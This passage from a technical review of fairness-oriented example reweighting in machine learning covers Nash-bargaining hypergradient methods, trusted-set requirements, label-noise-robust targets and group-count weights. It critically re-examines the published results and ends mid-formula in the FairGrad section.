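The product is close to zero if any group gains almost nothing, so a large gain for one group cannot make up for neglecting another. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The derivative of that sum with respect to $d$ must point along $d$ itself, so, after a suitable choice of scale,

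$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{h_k \cdot d}\, h_k.$$

The group coefficients are therefore $\beta_k = 1/(h_k \cdot d)$. Taking the dot product of both sides with each $h_k$ gives one equation per group:

$$\sum_{l=1}^{K} (h_k \cdot h_l)\,\beta_l = \frac{1}{\beta_k}.$$

The Nash-MTL derivation assumed linearly independent gradients. Zeng and colleagues drop that assumption, because groups that share a goal often have overlapping gradients.

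Suppose $h_1 \cdot h_1 = 4$, $h_1 \cdot h_2 = -1$ and $h_2 \cdot h_2 = 1$. The equations are $4\beta_1 - \beta_2 = 1/\beta_1$ and $-\beta_1 + \beta_2 = 1/\beta_2$, and their positive solution is $\beta_1 = 0.707$ and $\beta_2 = 1.414$. Group 1's loss then falls at the rate $1/0.707 = 1.414$ and group 2's at 0.707. Averaging the two hypergradients instead makes group 1's loss fall at the rate $(4-1)/2 = 1.5$ and group 2's at $(-1+1)/2 = 0$. The next table compares the rules with every direction scaled to the same length, assuming group 2 has the higher loss.

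| | Fall in loss, group 1 | Fall in loss, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average target | 2.45 | 0 |
| Gap target | −2.67 | 1.07 |
| Worst-group target | −1.41 | 1.41 |
| Nash bargaining | 1.41 | 0.71 |

With two groups the equations have a simple solution. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the two hypergradients,

$$\beta_k = \frac{1}{\|h_k\|\sqrt{1+\cos\varphi}}.$$

The rule scales both hypergradients to the same length and adds them, so the resulting direction $d$ is halfway between them. Here the hypergradients have lengths 2 and 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so $d$ is 60 degrees from each.

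Nash derived his solution from four conditions. No other outcome may be better for everyone, and the order of the players must not matter. The result must not change when options the players would not have chosen are removed, or when one player's utility is rescaled. Because of the last condition, multiplying one group's loss by ten does not change the direction of $d$, so a group cannot dominate only because its loss is large.

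Because of the same condition, the rule does not depend on which group is worse off. In the simulation, bargaining for all 1,000 steps brought more runs to the Pareto front, but runs that reached it tended to stop there with unequal losses. Zeng and colleagues therefore bargain only at first, for 100 steps in the simulation, and then switch to the chosen fairness target. The second stage moved the runs towards equal losses without moving them away from the front, though there is no proof that this will always happen.

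The rest of the algorithm follows the 2018 method. At each early step the software computes one hypergradient per group and solves for the coefficients. If it finds no solution, it uses the fairness target for that step. In the experiments on real data, bargaining lasted for 15 of the 50 passes, by which time the share of successful bargains had levelled off. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a bargaining pass takes 2 to 10 times as long as an ordinary one, and that the whole run takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as it would without bargaining. With 15 bargaining passes out of 50, the whole run should take 1.3 to 3.7 times as long, so their two estimates agree only if a bargaining pass takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

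The 2018 algorithm divides the weights by their sum, while this one divides them by their Euclidean length, which Zeng and colleagues found to work better. The total weight of a batch of 512 can then be anywhere from 1 to 22.6, depending on how evenly the weights are spread. As a result, the effective learning rate varies from batch to batch, which dividing by the sum prevents.

### A guarantee for the weights and not for the model

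Zeng and colleagues prove that a bargained update of the weights does not raise any group's trusted loss. The theorem assumes that bargaining succeeds and that each group's loss, as a function of the example weights, is smooth with constant $C$. The step size $\eta$ for the weights must satisfy

$$\eta \le \frac{2}{C K \beta_k} \quad \text{for every group } k.$$

Group $k$'s loss falls by $\eta\,(h_k \cdot d) = \eta/\beta_k$ to first order. Curvature can add back at most $C\eta^2\|d\|^2/2$, which equals $C\eta^2K/2$ because the squared length of $d$ is always $K$. When the condition holds, the first term is at least as large as the second, so the group's loss does not rise. In the worked case, $\eta$ can be at most $0.707/C$.

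The theorem applies to the provisional weights, before the algorithm sets the negative ones to zero, and that step can undo the benefit. Suppose group A's loss has gradient $(1,0)$, group B's has $(0,1)$, and the batch holds two training examples with gradients $(-1,3)$ and $(-3,1)$. The examples' scores are −1 and −3 with A, and 3 and 1 with B. By symmetry, the bargaining solution gives the two groups equal coefficients, so the combined scores are proportional to 2 and −2. A step with these weights would move the parameters in the direction opposite to $(-1,3) - (-3,1) = (2,2)$ and lower both losses. But the algorithm gives the second example a weight of zero, and a step on the first example alone raises A's loss. No set of non-negative weights could help A with this batch, even though the bargaining counts as successful.

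How often this happens in training is unknown. Zeng and colleagues measure agreement between hypergradients, not the change in each group's loss after the actual update. They also note that finding the Pareto front may be intractable for real datasets, so they could not check directly whether their models reach it.

### Seven settings on six datasets

The main experiments cover seven settings from six public datasets, with Adult Income used twice, once with sex and once with race as the sensitive attribute. The model is a small network with one hidden layer, and each result is an average over five runs. Each test set contains 3% of its dataset (10% for Student Performance), with equal numbers of people for every combination of group and label. The test set has about 1,460 people for Adult Income but only 64 for Student Performance, 56 for Communities and Crime and 36 for Titanic. The trusted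 sets are even smaller, with 4 to 30 people.

Zeng and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive above a random negative, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. However, the figures look like accuracies. Six settings have two groups, and each setting has eight models: unweighted training, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, and the three targets with and without bargaining. In 46 of these 48 cases, the overall figure equals the average of the two groups' figures, apart from rounding. Accuracy on a balanced test set must equal this average, but a true AUC need not. The software probably calculated the AUC from yes-or-no predictions, which on a balanced test set gives the accuracy.

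The two exceptions are probably misprints. One matters because it affects the largest reported gain from bargaining on Adult by sex. For the worst-group target without bargaining, the published overall figure is 0.810, but the group figures imply 0.835. The number 0.810 ± 0.004 also appears in the neighbouring column. If 0.835 is right, bargaining raised the overall figure by 0.002, not the reported 0.027.

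The next table gives the result for the worst-off group. The arrows lead from training with the target alone to training with bargaining first.

| | Unweighted | Average target | Gap target | Worst-group target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.770 | 0.805 → 0.807 | 0.763 → 0.795 | 0.809 → 0.814 |
| Adult, race | 0.544 | 0.755 → 0.760 | 0.540 → 0.688 | 0.694 → 0.703 |
| Bank Telemarketing, age | 0.691 | 0.675 → 0.686 | 0.686 → 0.764 | 0.649 → 0.683 |
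| Credit Default, sex | 0.622 | 0.612 → 0.603 | 0.545 → 0.595 | 0.674 → 0.650 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.500 | 0.643 → 0.636 | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0.629 → 0.629 |
| Titanic, sex | 0.944 | 0.944 → 0.956 | 0.933 → 0.967 | 0.944 → 0.956 |
| Student Performance, sex | 0.725 | 0.894 → 0.881 | 0.800 → 0.806 | 0.894 → 0.900 |

The gap between the best and worst groups, in the same layout, was as follows.

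| | Unweighted | Average target | Gap target | Worst-group target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.016 | 0.050 → 0.047 | 0.075 → 0.031 | 0.052 → 0.046 |
| Adult, race | 0.225 | 0.090 → 0.090 | 0.290 → 0.134 | 0.163 → 0.158 |
| Bank Telemarketing, age | 0.013 | 0.099 → 0.083 | 0.039 → 0.029 | 0.098 → 0.079 |
| Credit Default, sex | 0.024 | 0.037 → 0.025 | 0.017 → 0.033 | 0.016 → 0.022 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.050 | 0.071 → 0.129 | 0.107 → 0.136 | 0.114 → 0.114 |
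| Titanic, sex | 0.056 | 0.044 → 0.044 | 0.033 → 0.011 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
| Student Performance, sex | 0.119 | 0.013 → 0.037 | 0.056 → 0.031 | 0.031 → 0.025 |

Without bargaining, the gap target was poor at closing gaps. It had the smallest gap of the three targets on Bank Telemarketing and tied for the smallest on Titanic, but it had the largest in both Adult settings. It also had the lowest worst-group result in six of the seven settings. The average target, which does not optimize any fairness measure, did at least as well for the worst group as the worst-group target in five settings. On Adult by race, the average target cut the gap from 0.225 to 0.090, a 60% reduction that the paper misreports as 96%.

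Bargaining helped the gap target most, as expected from its high rate of conflict. On Bank Telemarketing, the share of batches in which the combined direction agreed with every group rose from zero to 76.9% for the gap target and from 60.3% to 80.0% for the average target. The clearest gain was on Adult by race, where the gap target's overall figure rose by 9%, from 0.710 to 0.775, and its gap fell by 54%. The 95% confidence intervals before and after do not overlap. Even so, the average target without bargaining was better on all three measures.

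On Bank Telemarketing, bargaining raised the gap target's overall figure by 10%, from 0.706 to 0.779, and its worst-group figure from 0.686 to 0.764. The resulting model was the best in that setting on both measures. The intervals overlap because the runs without bargaining varied widely (0.706 ± 0.101), so bargaining may mainly help by preventing an occasional bad run.

The tables do not support Zeng and colleagues' claim that their framework uniformly improves the one-stage methods. Across the 21 comparisons, the worst group's result rose in 15, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 2. The gap narrowed in 12 and widened in 5. The paper prints one of the falls, from 0.894 to 0.881 on Student Performance, as a gain of 0.013. Only four of the 15 rises have intervals that do not overlap, and three of those are for the gap target.

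The headline reduction in disparity of "up to 67%" comes from the Titanic dataset, where the gap fell from 0.033 to 0.011. Each group has 18 people in the test set, so a difference of one correct answer between groups in one run adds 0.011 to the average gap over five runs. The reduction therefore amounts to two predictions across all five runs.

Bargaining failed on two datasets. On Credit Default, it lowered the worst-group target's result on every measure and nearly doubled the gap between groups under the gap target. On Communities and Crime, it widened the gap under the average target from 0.071 to 0.129, and under the gap target the model performed at the level of guessing on the worst group. Zeng and colleagues attribute these failures to uninformative trusted sets, since the features in both datasets are weak predictors of the labels. That may be part of the reason, but by their own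 measure the trusted set for Adult grouped by sex was only slightly more informative than the one for Credit Default, and bargaining did no harm there.

For Communities and Crime, they also blame a low rate of successful bargaining, although they report that a solution was possible in about 80% of batches. With the worst-group target, the results and their intervals are the same to three decimals with and without bargaining. That would be unlikely if bargaining had changed most of the early updates, so the solver may have failed in nearly every batch.

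With two groups, finding a common direction should rarely fail. Two hypergradients share one unless either is zero or they point in exactly opposite directions, and the formula above needs no solver. The missing fifth of batches is probably due to numerical trouble when the hypergradients are nearly opposite.

On Adult by sex, unweighted training had a smaller gap between groups than every reweighted model, at 0.016 against 0.031 or more. It also had the smallest gap on Bank Telemarketing and on Communities and Crime, where it was no better than guessing for one group. A smaller gap can come with lower scores for both groups. On Adult by sex, unweighted training scored 0.770 for one sex and 0.786 for the other, while the average target scored 0.805 and 0.855. Both groups gained, but the better-off group gained about twice as much. Of these two models, someone who cares most about equal treatment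 would choose the unweighted one, and someone who cares most about the worse-off group would choose the one trained with the average target.

Zeng and colleagues also trained on small, very uneven subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five trusted images per group. On these subsets, the two-stage method had higher accuracy on the worst class than the one-stage methods, and its results varied less between runs.

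### Other ways to settle a conflict

Later tests of the bargaining rule come from multi-task learning. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) found that when gradients both conflict and differ greatly in length, the Nash-MTL solver often reports that no solution exists, and the program skips the step. These failures support the suspicion about the solver in the fairness experiments. Nash-MTL still made more even progress across tasks than two rival rules, PCGrad and CAGrad, and had better overall results. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) reports that methods of this kind, including Nash-MTL, can harm performance when the tasks mostly help one another. Groups in a fairness problem often help one another because they share a task, and the average target's good results without bargaining are consistent with this.

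*End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) uses two simpler rules for combining gradients to reconcile accuracy, fairness and the quality of decisions based on predictions. Projection, as in PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes another gradient and adds up what is left. The minimum-norm rule takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the case with products 4, −1 and 1, scaled to the same length as before, projection lowers the two losses at rates of 1.85 and 0.46, and the minimum-norm rule lowers both at 0.93. Either rule avoids the zero that averaging gives the second group. In the simulation of Zeng and colleagues, projection favoured the group with the larger loss and was slower to reach the front, but they did not test it on real data.

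*Balancing Fairness and Performance in Healthcare AI* (2025) reconciles the gradient of a prediction loss with that of an equalized-odds penalty. This addresses a conflict between accuracy and fairness, but a step that reduces both the loss and the penalty can still harm one of the groups.

Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, object to the Nash solution itself. If developers move to a more flexible type of model, the Nash solution can leave some group worse off than before. They prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which looks at how much of its possible improvement each group obtains. For group $k$ this share is

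$$\rho_k = \frac{\text{baseline loss} - \text{loss of the shared model}}{\text{baseline loss} - \text{loss of the best model for group } k},$$

and the shared model should make the smallest share as large as possible. The baseline is a simple predictor such as the overall mean.

Their main example predicts income from age in North Dakota, where age lowers the loss about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret, the distance between a group's loss and its best possible loss, gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline. It also made white workers' loss worse than the baseline by 74% of their possible improvement. The new criterion gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement. The two groups' possible improvements were roughly equal in only 27% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature.

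Under this criterion, no group ends up worse than the baseline, whereas the theorem of Zeng and colleagues compares each step only with the one before. But Han and colleagues tested the criterion on linear models and leave its use with large networks open. It also requires an estimate of the best model for each group, which a trusted set of a dozen people cannot provide. If the criterion were used as the target for the example weights, it would put its whole coefficient on the group with the smallest share, so it could cause conflicts between groups as the worst-group target does.

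*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) keeps the Nash product but changes the disagreement point, the point from which it measures gains. Its first phase looks for an equilibrium in which each objective is optimised only for itself, and its second maximises the product of the improvements on that equilibrium. Zeng and colleagues had left disagreement points other than "no update" to future work because a different point might bring conflicts back.

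*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* avoids the conflict by using one weight per group. Under mild conditions, any model that minimises a sum of the group losses with non-negative weights lies on the Pareto front, and the method searches the front for the model with the best fairness score. This guarantee of Pareto optimality is lost if weights differ within a group, for example by class, because the weighted loss is no longer a combination of the group losses. Example weights differ within groups by design, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

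*A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) treats the weighting of training data against several trusted sets as a problem with several objectives from the start, instead of fixing a target and repairing the conflicts. Each training set has a single weight. The experiment trains a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, on three datasets, one of which has random scores, to find a good compromise between criteria such as coherence and verbosity. The same formulation could apply to groups of people, with one trusted set per group.

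## What the trusted set must contain

Ren and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the loss on trusted examples that are clean, unbiased and consistent with how the model will be evaluated. These examples are the alignment score's only source of information about what the model should do, so any flaw in them also distorts the training goal.

The white vehicles from the earlier example show how this works. Suppose the model gives each photograph a probability $p$ of being a van. The trusted set contains similar photographs, all of ambulances, but a careless annotator has labelled a share $q$ of them "van". The average error signal on these trusted photographs is $(p-q,\; q-p)$, and the error signal of a training photograph labelled "ambulance" is $(p, -p)$. If the input similarity is 1, as before, the last layer contributes

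$$2p\,(p-q)$$

to that photograph's score. For $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0$ this is the 1.62 of the earlier example. For $q = 0.3$ it is 1.08, so the photographs labelled "ambulance" still gain weight. As the model learns from them, $p$ falls, and the contribution reaches zero at $p = q$. Below that point, photographs labelled "van" gain weight instead. The weights therefore steer the model towards the trusted set's own share of wrong labels. If 30% are wrong, the model settles near 70% for "ambulance" and still answers correctly. If 60% are wrong, it keeps answering "van".

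A developer has to decide how large and clean the trusted set should be, which groups it should cover, and who chooses its examples. Most experiments concern size and cleanliness. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effect of the set's quality and bias was still not fully understood.

### How many examples

Ren and colleagues varied the number of trusted images on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped to a single class. Using only 15 images in total across the ten classes lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on the trusted images did much worse with 15 images and caught up at around 1,000, or 100 per class. Fine-tuning needs more images because it learns from them directly. Ren and colleagues conclude that the trusted set acts more like a regulariser than a source of data. It must still provide some information,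 because random weights, which also regularise, were 17 points less accurate than the method with this kind of error.

*Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* repeats the experiment with uniform flips, keeping the training set at 45,000 images in every run. Extra trusted images again helped little, and a very large trusted set even lowered accuracy. A very small one caused a large drop, although the paper describes its result as agreeing with the one from 2018. A handful of trusted images may be enough to expose background flips, which produce only one kind of wrong label, whereas uniform flips produce wrong labels in every class.

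Fairness targets need more examples because they depend on differences between groups. Suppose a trusted batch holds ten actual positives from each of two groups, and predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of $0.3\sqrt{2/10} \approx 0.13$. If the true gap is 0.11, the group with the lower true average will have the higher average in about one batch in five, and the gap target will then favour examples that widen the true gap. With 100 positives per group, this happens in about one batch in 200. Small trusted sets can also be uninformative, which is how Zeng and colleagues explain the two datasets where bargaining failed.

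### When the trusted labels are wrong

Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, argue that the trusted labels can contain errors if the loss on the trusted set is chosen well. They change only this loss in Meta-Weight-Net, replacing cross-entropy with mean absolute error (MAE), the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label. This equals $2(1-u_y)$, where $u_y$ is the predicted probability of the labelled class.

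With predictions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes, the MAE is 0.6, 1.6 or 1.8, depending on the label. The three values add up to 4, and they would add up to 4 for any other predictions too. Now suppose that, with probability $\eta$, an annotator replaces a trusted label with one drawn at random from all $K$ classes. The expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(y) + \frac{\eta}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell(c).$$

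The sum of the loss over the three labels is constant, so its gradient is zero. The target gradient is therefore on average $(1-\eta)$ times the gradient with correct labels and has the same direction. With cross-entropy, the sum is not constant. It is 4.27 for the predictions above and 3.30 for equal probabilities, so the wrong labels also push the model's predictions towards equal probabilities.

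The argument holds only on average, so the gradient from a single noisy batch can point the wrong way, and Ghosh and Lan's bound on the speed of convergence worsens by a factor of at least $1/(1-\eta)$. The argument also fails when labels flip to fixed classes, because the expected gradient mixes the true class with a particular wrong one. Both cases were tested with 1,000 trusted images that had the same kind of errors as the training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In the "two-class flips" rows, each class's wrong labels all come from two other classes.

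| | Clean trusted set | Noisy, cross-entropy | Noisy, MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 86.5 | 84.3 | 86.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% two-class flips | 87.0 | 87.9 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | 70.4 | 63.0 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% uniform | 63.3 | 55.8 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% two-class flips | 57.4 | 56.5 | 57.4 |

With uniform label errors on CIFAR-100, mean absolute error (MAE) recovered all of the 7 to 8 points of accuracy that cross-entropy lost. Results were mixed when labels flipped to fixed classes. With 30% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped to one other class, MAE reached 88.7% accuracy and the clean set reached 91.0%, but cross-entropy with noisy labels did better than both.

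These results may not carry over to the method of Ren and colleagues. A rough trusted set may be enough to shape Meta-Weight-Net's single curve, but their method scores every image separately. Better detection of wrong labels also did not always improve accuracy. For CIFAR-100 with two-class flips, the weights learned with MAE separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for the weights learned with the clean set, yet accuracy was the same. Ghosh and Lan suspect that the MAE weights were too similar to make a difference.

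### Doing without trusted data

*Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* takes its trusted set from the training data. Its method, FSR, keeps a class-balanced buffer of a few thousand examples and refills it after every pass. It ranks the candidates by how much the look-ahead step lowers their loss, so an example whose loss falls from 2.3 to 1.9 scores 0.4. Examples the network has already fitted score low because they have little loss left to remove. Mislabelled examples also tend to score low, because their labels contradict the pattern the network is learning and their loss falls slowly.

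On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label flips, FSR reached 93.7%, compared with 86.9% for the method of Ren et al. with clean images. But FSR also corrected labels and trained on blends of images, so the gain can't be attributed to the weights alone. Its tests on rare classes left out both additions, and FSR helped little in them. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.6 points above ordinary training at an imbalance factor of 200, but 1.3 and 0.3 points below it at factors of 50 and 10. Meta-Weight-Net, with ten trusted images per class, gained about 3 points at each factor. FSR also weakened when 80% of the labels were wrong, because fewer of the examples in its buffer had correct labels.

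Other methods replace the trusted set with different assumptions. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) uses the hardest training examples, which suits data with rare cases better than data with wrong labels. DAC-MR rewards a model for giving consistent answers on altered copies of the same input, according to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026). STORM, from *Learning from Noisy Labels via Self-Taught On-the-Fly Meta Loss Rescaling* (2024), draws its trusted batches from the noisy data and weights their losses with the function it is training. The hope is that the function lowers the weights of outliers, since that reduces the trusted loss most. However, the weighted loss also falls if the weights shrink and the model stays the same.

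Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, use a weighted target of this kind, and their results show the problem. Their method has only three adjustable numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$, which start at 10, 2 and 6. Let $s_y$ be the probability that the model gives to the observed label and $s_{\max}$ the highest probability that it gives to any label. With $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the weight is

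$$w = \sigma(\alpha s_y - s_{\max}) + \sigma(s_{\max} - \beta s_y) + e^{-(\delta s_y - s_{\max})^2/2}.$$

After each training step, the software freezes the model and updates the three numbers by gradient descent to reduce the weighted loss on a validation batch. This batch may contain wrong labels.

Wrong validation labels seem to affect the method very little. With 20% of the CIFAR-100 training labels wrong, it raised accuracy by 0.67 points when every validation label was correct and by 0.59 points when 90% of them were wrong. The size of the validation set also made little difference.

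Moturu and colleagues' method tolerates bad validation labels because the labels can hardly change what it does. Raising $\alpha$ raises the weight of every example, so lowering $\alpha$ always lowers the weighted loss, and the opposite holds for $\beta$. Moturu and colleagues show that $\alpha$ always falls and $\beta$ always rises, apart from the effect of a small penalty on their size. The update of $\delta$ also lowers the weights. The labels affect the speed of these changes, but the method would make much the same adjustments with any labels. Its robustness is therefore not evidence that methods with an unweighted target, such as that of Ren et al. (2018), can tolerate bad trusted data.

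The formula also does not give suspect labels less weight. At the starting values, an example has a weight of 1.29 if the model gives its label a probability of 0.9, and 1.93 if the model gives its label 0.05 and another class 0.9. The method improves results on noisy data, for example from 69.2% to 71.4% on Clothing1M, but the gains must come from something other than filtering out examples that contradict the model.

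### Covering many groups

LiLAW uses no group information. On Adult Income, it narrowed the gap in true positive rate between women and men from 5.2 to 2.5 points. But for the 94 people listed as American Indian in the test data, the true positive rate moved from 2.9 points above that of white people to 11.4 points below it. With so few people this may be chance, but nothing in the target would have prevented it.

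A fairness target can protect only the groups that the trusted set covers, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so including 20 trusted examples of each requires 20,480 examples. Rare combinations may not exist in the data. In CelebA, 26.7% of the faces have arched eyebrows. If ten independent attributes were each that common, the 202,599 photographs would contain an average of 0.4 faces with all ten.

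Liu and colleagues avoid the combinations by treating each attribute separately. Their method, Bayesian Network-informed Meta Reweighting (BNMR), averages the unfairness over the attributes, so ten attributes define only 20 groups. However, this can hide unfairness between combinations. Suppose a model's true positive rate is 90% for faces with both big lips and arched eyebrows and for faces with neither, but 50% for faces with just one of the two. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 70% with or without each attribute, so neither attribute shows a gap, even though the combinations differ by up to 40 points.

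For each attribute, BNMR draws a small trusted set (20 images in the experiments) with equal numbers of faces with and without the attribute. The fairness loss is the gap between the two groups' average predicted probabilities among the actual positives. As in FORML, a look-ahead step links this loss to the example weights.

A set balanced for one attribute may be unbalanced for others, because facial features are correlated. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. They learn the links between attributes from the training data, add a node for the model's prediction, and update that node during training. The network supplies a correction factor, which they call the calibrator, through Bayes' rule:

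$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = 1)\;\frac{P(A = a \mid \hat Y = 1)}{P(A = a)}.$$

Suppose 25% of all faces have arched eyebrows, but 35% of the faces that the model classifies as attractive do. The factor is $0.35/0.25 = 1.4$ for arched eyebrows and $0.65/0.75 = 0.87$ for the rest. If the model classifies half of all faces as attractive, it does so for 70% of faces with arched eyebrows and 43% of the rest.

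This step is doubtful as published, first because the formula isn't restricted to actual positives, as equal opportunity requires. Bayes' rule also needs the overall rate $P(\hat Y = 1)$, but the fairness loss averages probabilities within each group. If the software multiplies these group averages by the factor, it counts the group difference twice. In the example, 70% would become 98% and 43% would become 38%, widening the gap from 27 points to 60. The correction would still go in the right direction.

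A softmax with a temperature of 0.9 then turns the stored numbers into weights. Two examples with stored numbers of 1 and 0 get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, so the best setting was close to an ordinary softmax.

Liu and colleagues trained on 50,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a face is labelled "attractive" or "smiling". They used either three attributes (big lips, arched eyebrows and big nose) or those three plus double chin and no beard. The table gives TPRD in percentage points, averaged over the attributes. Accuracy differed by less than half a point within each task.

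| | Attractive, 3 attributes | Attractive, 5 attributes | Smiling, 3 attributes | Smiling, 5 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.79 | 16.84 | 5.13 | 4.60 |
| Random weights | 9.76 | 13.56 | 5.35 | 4.60 |
| FORML | 10.08 | 12.66 | 4.78 | 4.17 |
| BNMR | 8.67 | 10.76 | 4.12 | 3.88 |

BNMR had the smallest gap of these four methods in every column. But on attractiveness with three attributes, random weights beat FORML, even though they depend on neither the attributes nor the trusted set. With five attributes, random weights reduced the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 6.1 for BNMR. Part of every gain may therefore come from regularisation, or from chance, since Liu and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

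At least one figure in the last column must be wrong. Liu and colleagues also report a relative measure, which divides the difference between two true positive rates by one of the rates. Because no rate exceeds 1, this measure can never be smaller than TPRD, yet for BNMR it is 2.50 and TPRD is 3.88. If the two numbers were swapped by mistake, BNMR did better than the table suggests.

It is unclear from the ablations how much the calibrator contributes. Liu and colleagues call it the most important part because removing it raised the gap on attractiveness with five attributes from 10.76 to 19.16. However, all three figures in that row match those for knowledge distillation, a rival method, in the main results, and the corresponding row for smiling matches FORML's. Other parts of the design do seem to help, since the gap rose to 12.30 without the softmax and to 15.41 without updates to the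 prediction node.

BNMR also narrowed the gap between men and women, which it did not target. When predicting attractiveness, TPRD between the two groups was 29.9 points with ordinary training, 26.8 with FORML and 22.0 with BNMR. Facial features such as beards are strongly correlated with gender, so balancing them partly balances gender. Liu and colleagues propose using such features in place of missing demographic labels, but 22 points is still a large gap.

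### What a balanced set assumes

The number of trusted examples from each group affects how much that group's errors count, so giving every group the same number is not a neutral choice. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the population and group B 10%, and a change to the weights raises A's average loss by 0.03 and lowers B's by 0.10. The average loss falls by 0.035 on a balanced trusted set but rises by 0.017 across the population. A developer who wants the lowest total error should reject the change, and one who thinks both groups matter equally should accept it.

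Balancing the labels as well changes what the model's probabilities mean. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a symptom is ten times as common among them as among the healthy. Someone with the symptom has a 9% chance of being ill. In a trusted set with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, that chance is 91%, and the weights would push the model's predictions towards 91%. That may be acceptable if the model only has to rank patients, but not if a doctor reads its output as a probability.

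Balancing the trusted set also does not correct wrong labels that fall mainly on one group. Suppose the model refused eight good applicants in group B and the lender's records wrongly list them as defaulters. Group B's measured true positive rate then rises from 60% to 100%, above group A's 90%, so the fairness target would treat A as the neglected group. MAE does not help here because Ghosh and Lan's guarantee requires errors spread evenly over the classes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to test their method on tasks with a more objective ground truth than attractiveness.

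How examples are chosen for the trusted set matters as much as how many there are. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* assumes that selection does not depend on an example's true label and that every example has some chance of being selected. A lender would struggle to meet either condition because it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so people it has always refused cannot enter the set with a known outcome. A set of volunteers has a similar weakness if people with good payment records are more willing to take part.

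The developer also decides which attributes to balance. Liu and colleagues chose five clearly visible facial features for their experiments and recommend using a fairness audit to guide the choice in real use. An audit can find neglected groups before training starts, but only if someone has recorded the attributes that define them.

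## Fairness weights from influence functions and from group membership

Developers can also set fairness weights from group membership or influence functions, without a look-ahead step. Membership methods give the same weight to every example in a group, or to every example with the same group and label. Influence methods give each example its own weight, as one-step methods do, but derive it from a model that has finished training.

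### Counting groups and labels

The simplest membership weights come from counting. In 2012 Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed weights that remove the statistical link between group and label from the training data. An example from group $a$ with label $y$ gets the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)} = \frac{n_a\, n_y}{n\; n_{a,y}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $n_a$ the number in the group, $n_y$ the number with the label and $n_{a,y}$ the number with both. The numerator $P(a)\,P(y)$ is the share of the data that the combination would have if group and label were independent.

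Suppose a lender has records of two groups of 50 people. In group A, 40 people repaid their loans, and in group B, 10 did, so half of all 100 people repaid. Each person in A who repaid gets a weight of $50 \times 50 / (100 \times 40) = 0.625$, and each who defaulted gets $50 \times 50 / (100 \times 10) = 2.5$. In B, each person who repaid gets 2.5 and each who defaulted gets 0.625. Each of the four combinations of group and outcome then has a total weight of 25, so both groups have a 50% repayment rate in the weighted data.

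The weights also change whom the model approves. If the model can tell the groups apart, the weights cut the predicted odds of repayment in A to a quarter, since $0.625/2.5 = 1/4$, and quadruple them in B. To reach a predicted probability of 50%, a person in A needs a real chance of 80% and a person in B needs only 20%. The lender now refuses people in A whose real chance is between 50% and 80%, although most of them would repay. That may be a reasonable correction if the old records wrongly list many good payers in B as defaulters. If the records are right, the weights raise A's false negative rate.

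Group sizes matter too. Suppose A has only 10 of the 100 people and the repayment rates are still 80% and 20%. Overall 26% repay, so people in A who repaid get a weight of $0.26/0.8 = 0.325$ and those who defaulted get $0.74/0.2 = 3.7$. A person in A now needs a 92% real chance of repaying, while the threshold for B falls only from 50% to 42%, so most of the change falls on the smaller group. This fits the higher false negative rate that Ionescu and colleagues found for such a group in their November 2026 simulations.

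### Group weights that follow the model

Kamiran and Calders's weights do not depend on the model. *FairGrad* (Maheshwari and Perrot, 2022) instead updates one weight per group after every batch, based on the model's current errors. The method covers several fairness notions. The simplest is accuracy parity, which requires the same error rate in every group. Under accuracy parity, the fairness level of group $k$ is the overall error rate minus the group's own, so it is positive for a group that does better than average.

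For each group the software keeps a running total $\lambda_k$. After each batch it adds the fairness level times a small rate $\eta$, usually 0.01. The weight on the group's average loss is

$$w_k = p_k + \sum_{k'} C_{k'}^{k}\,\lambda_{k'},$$

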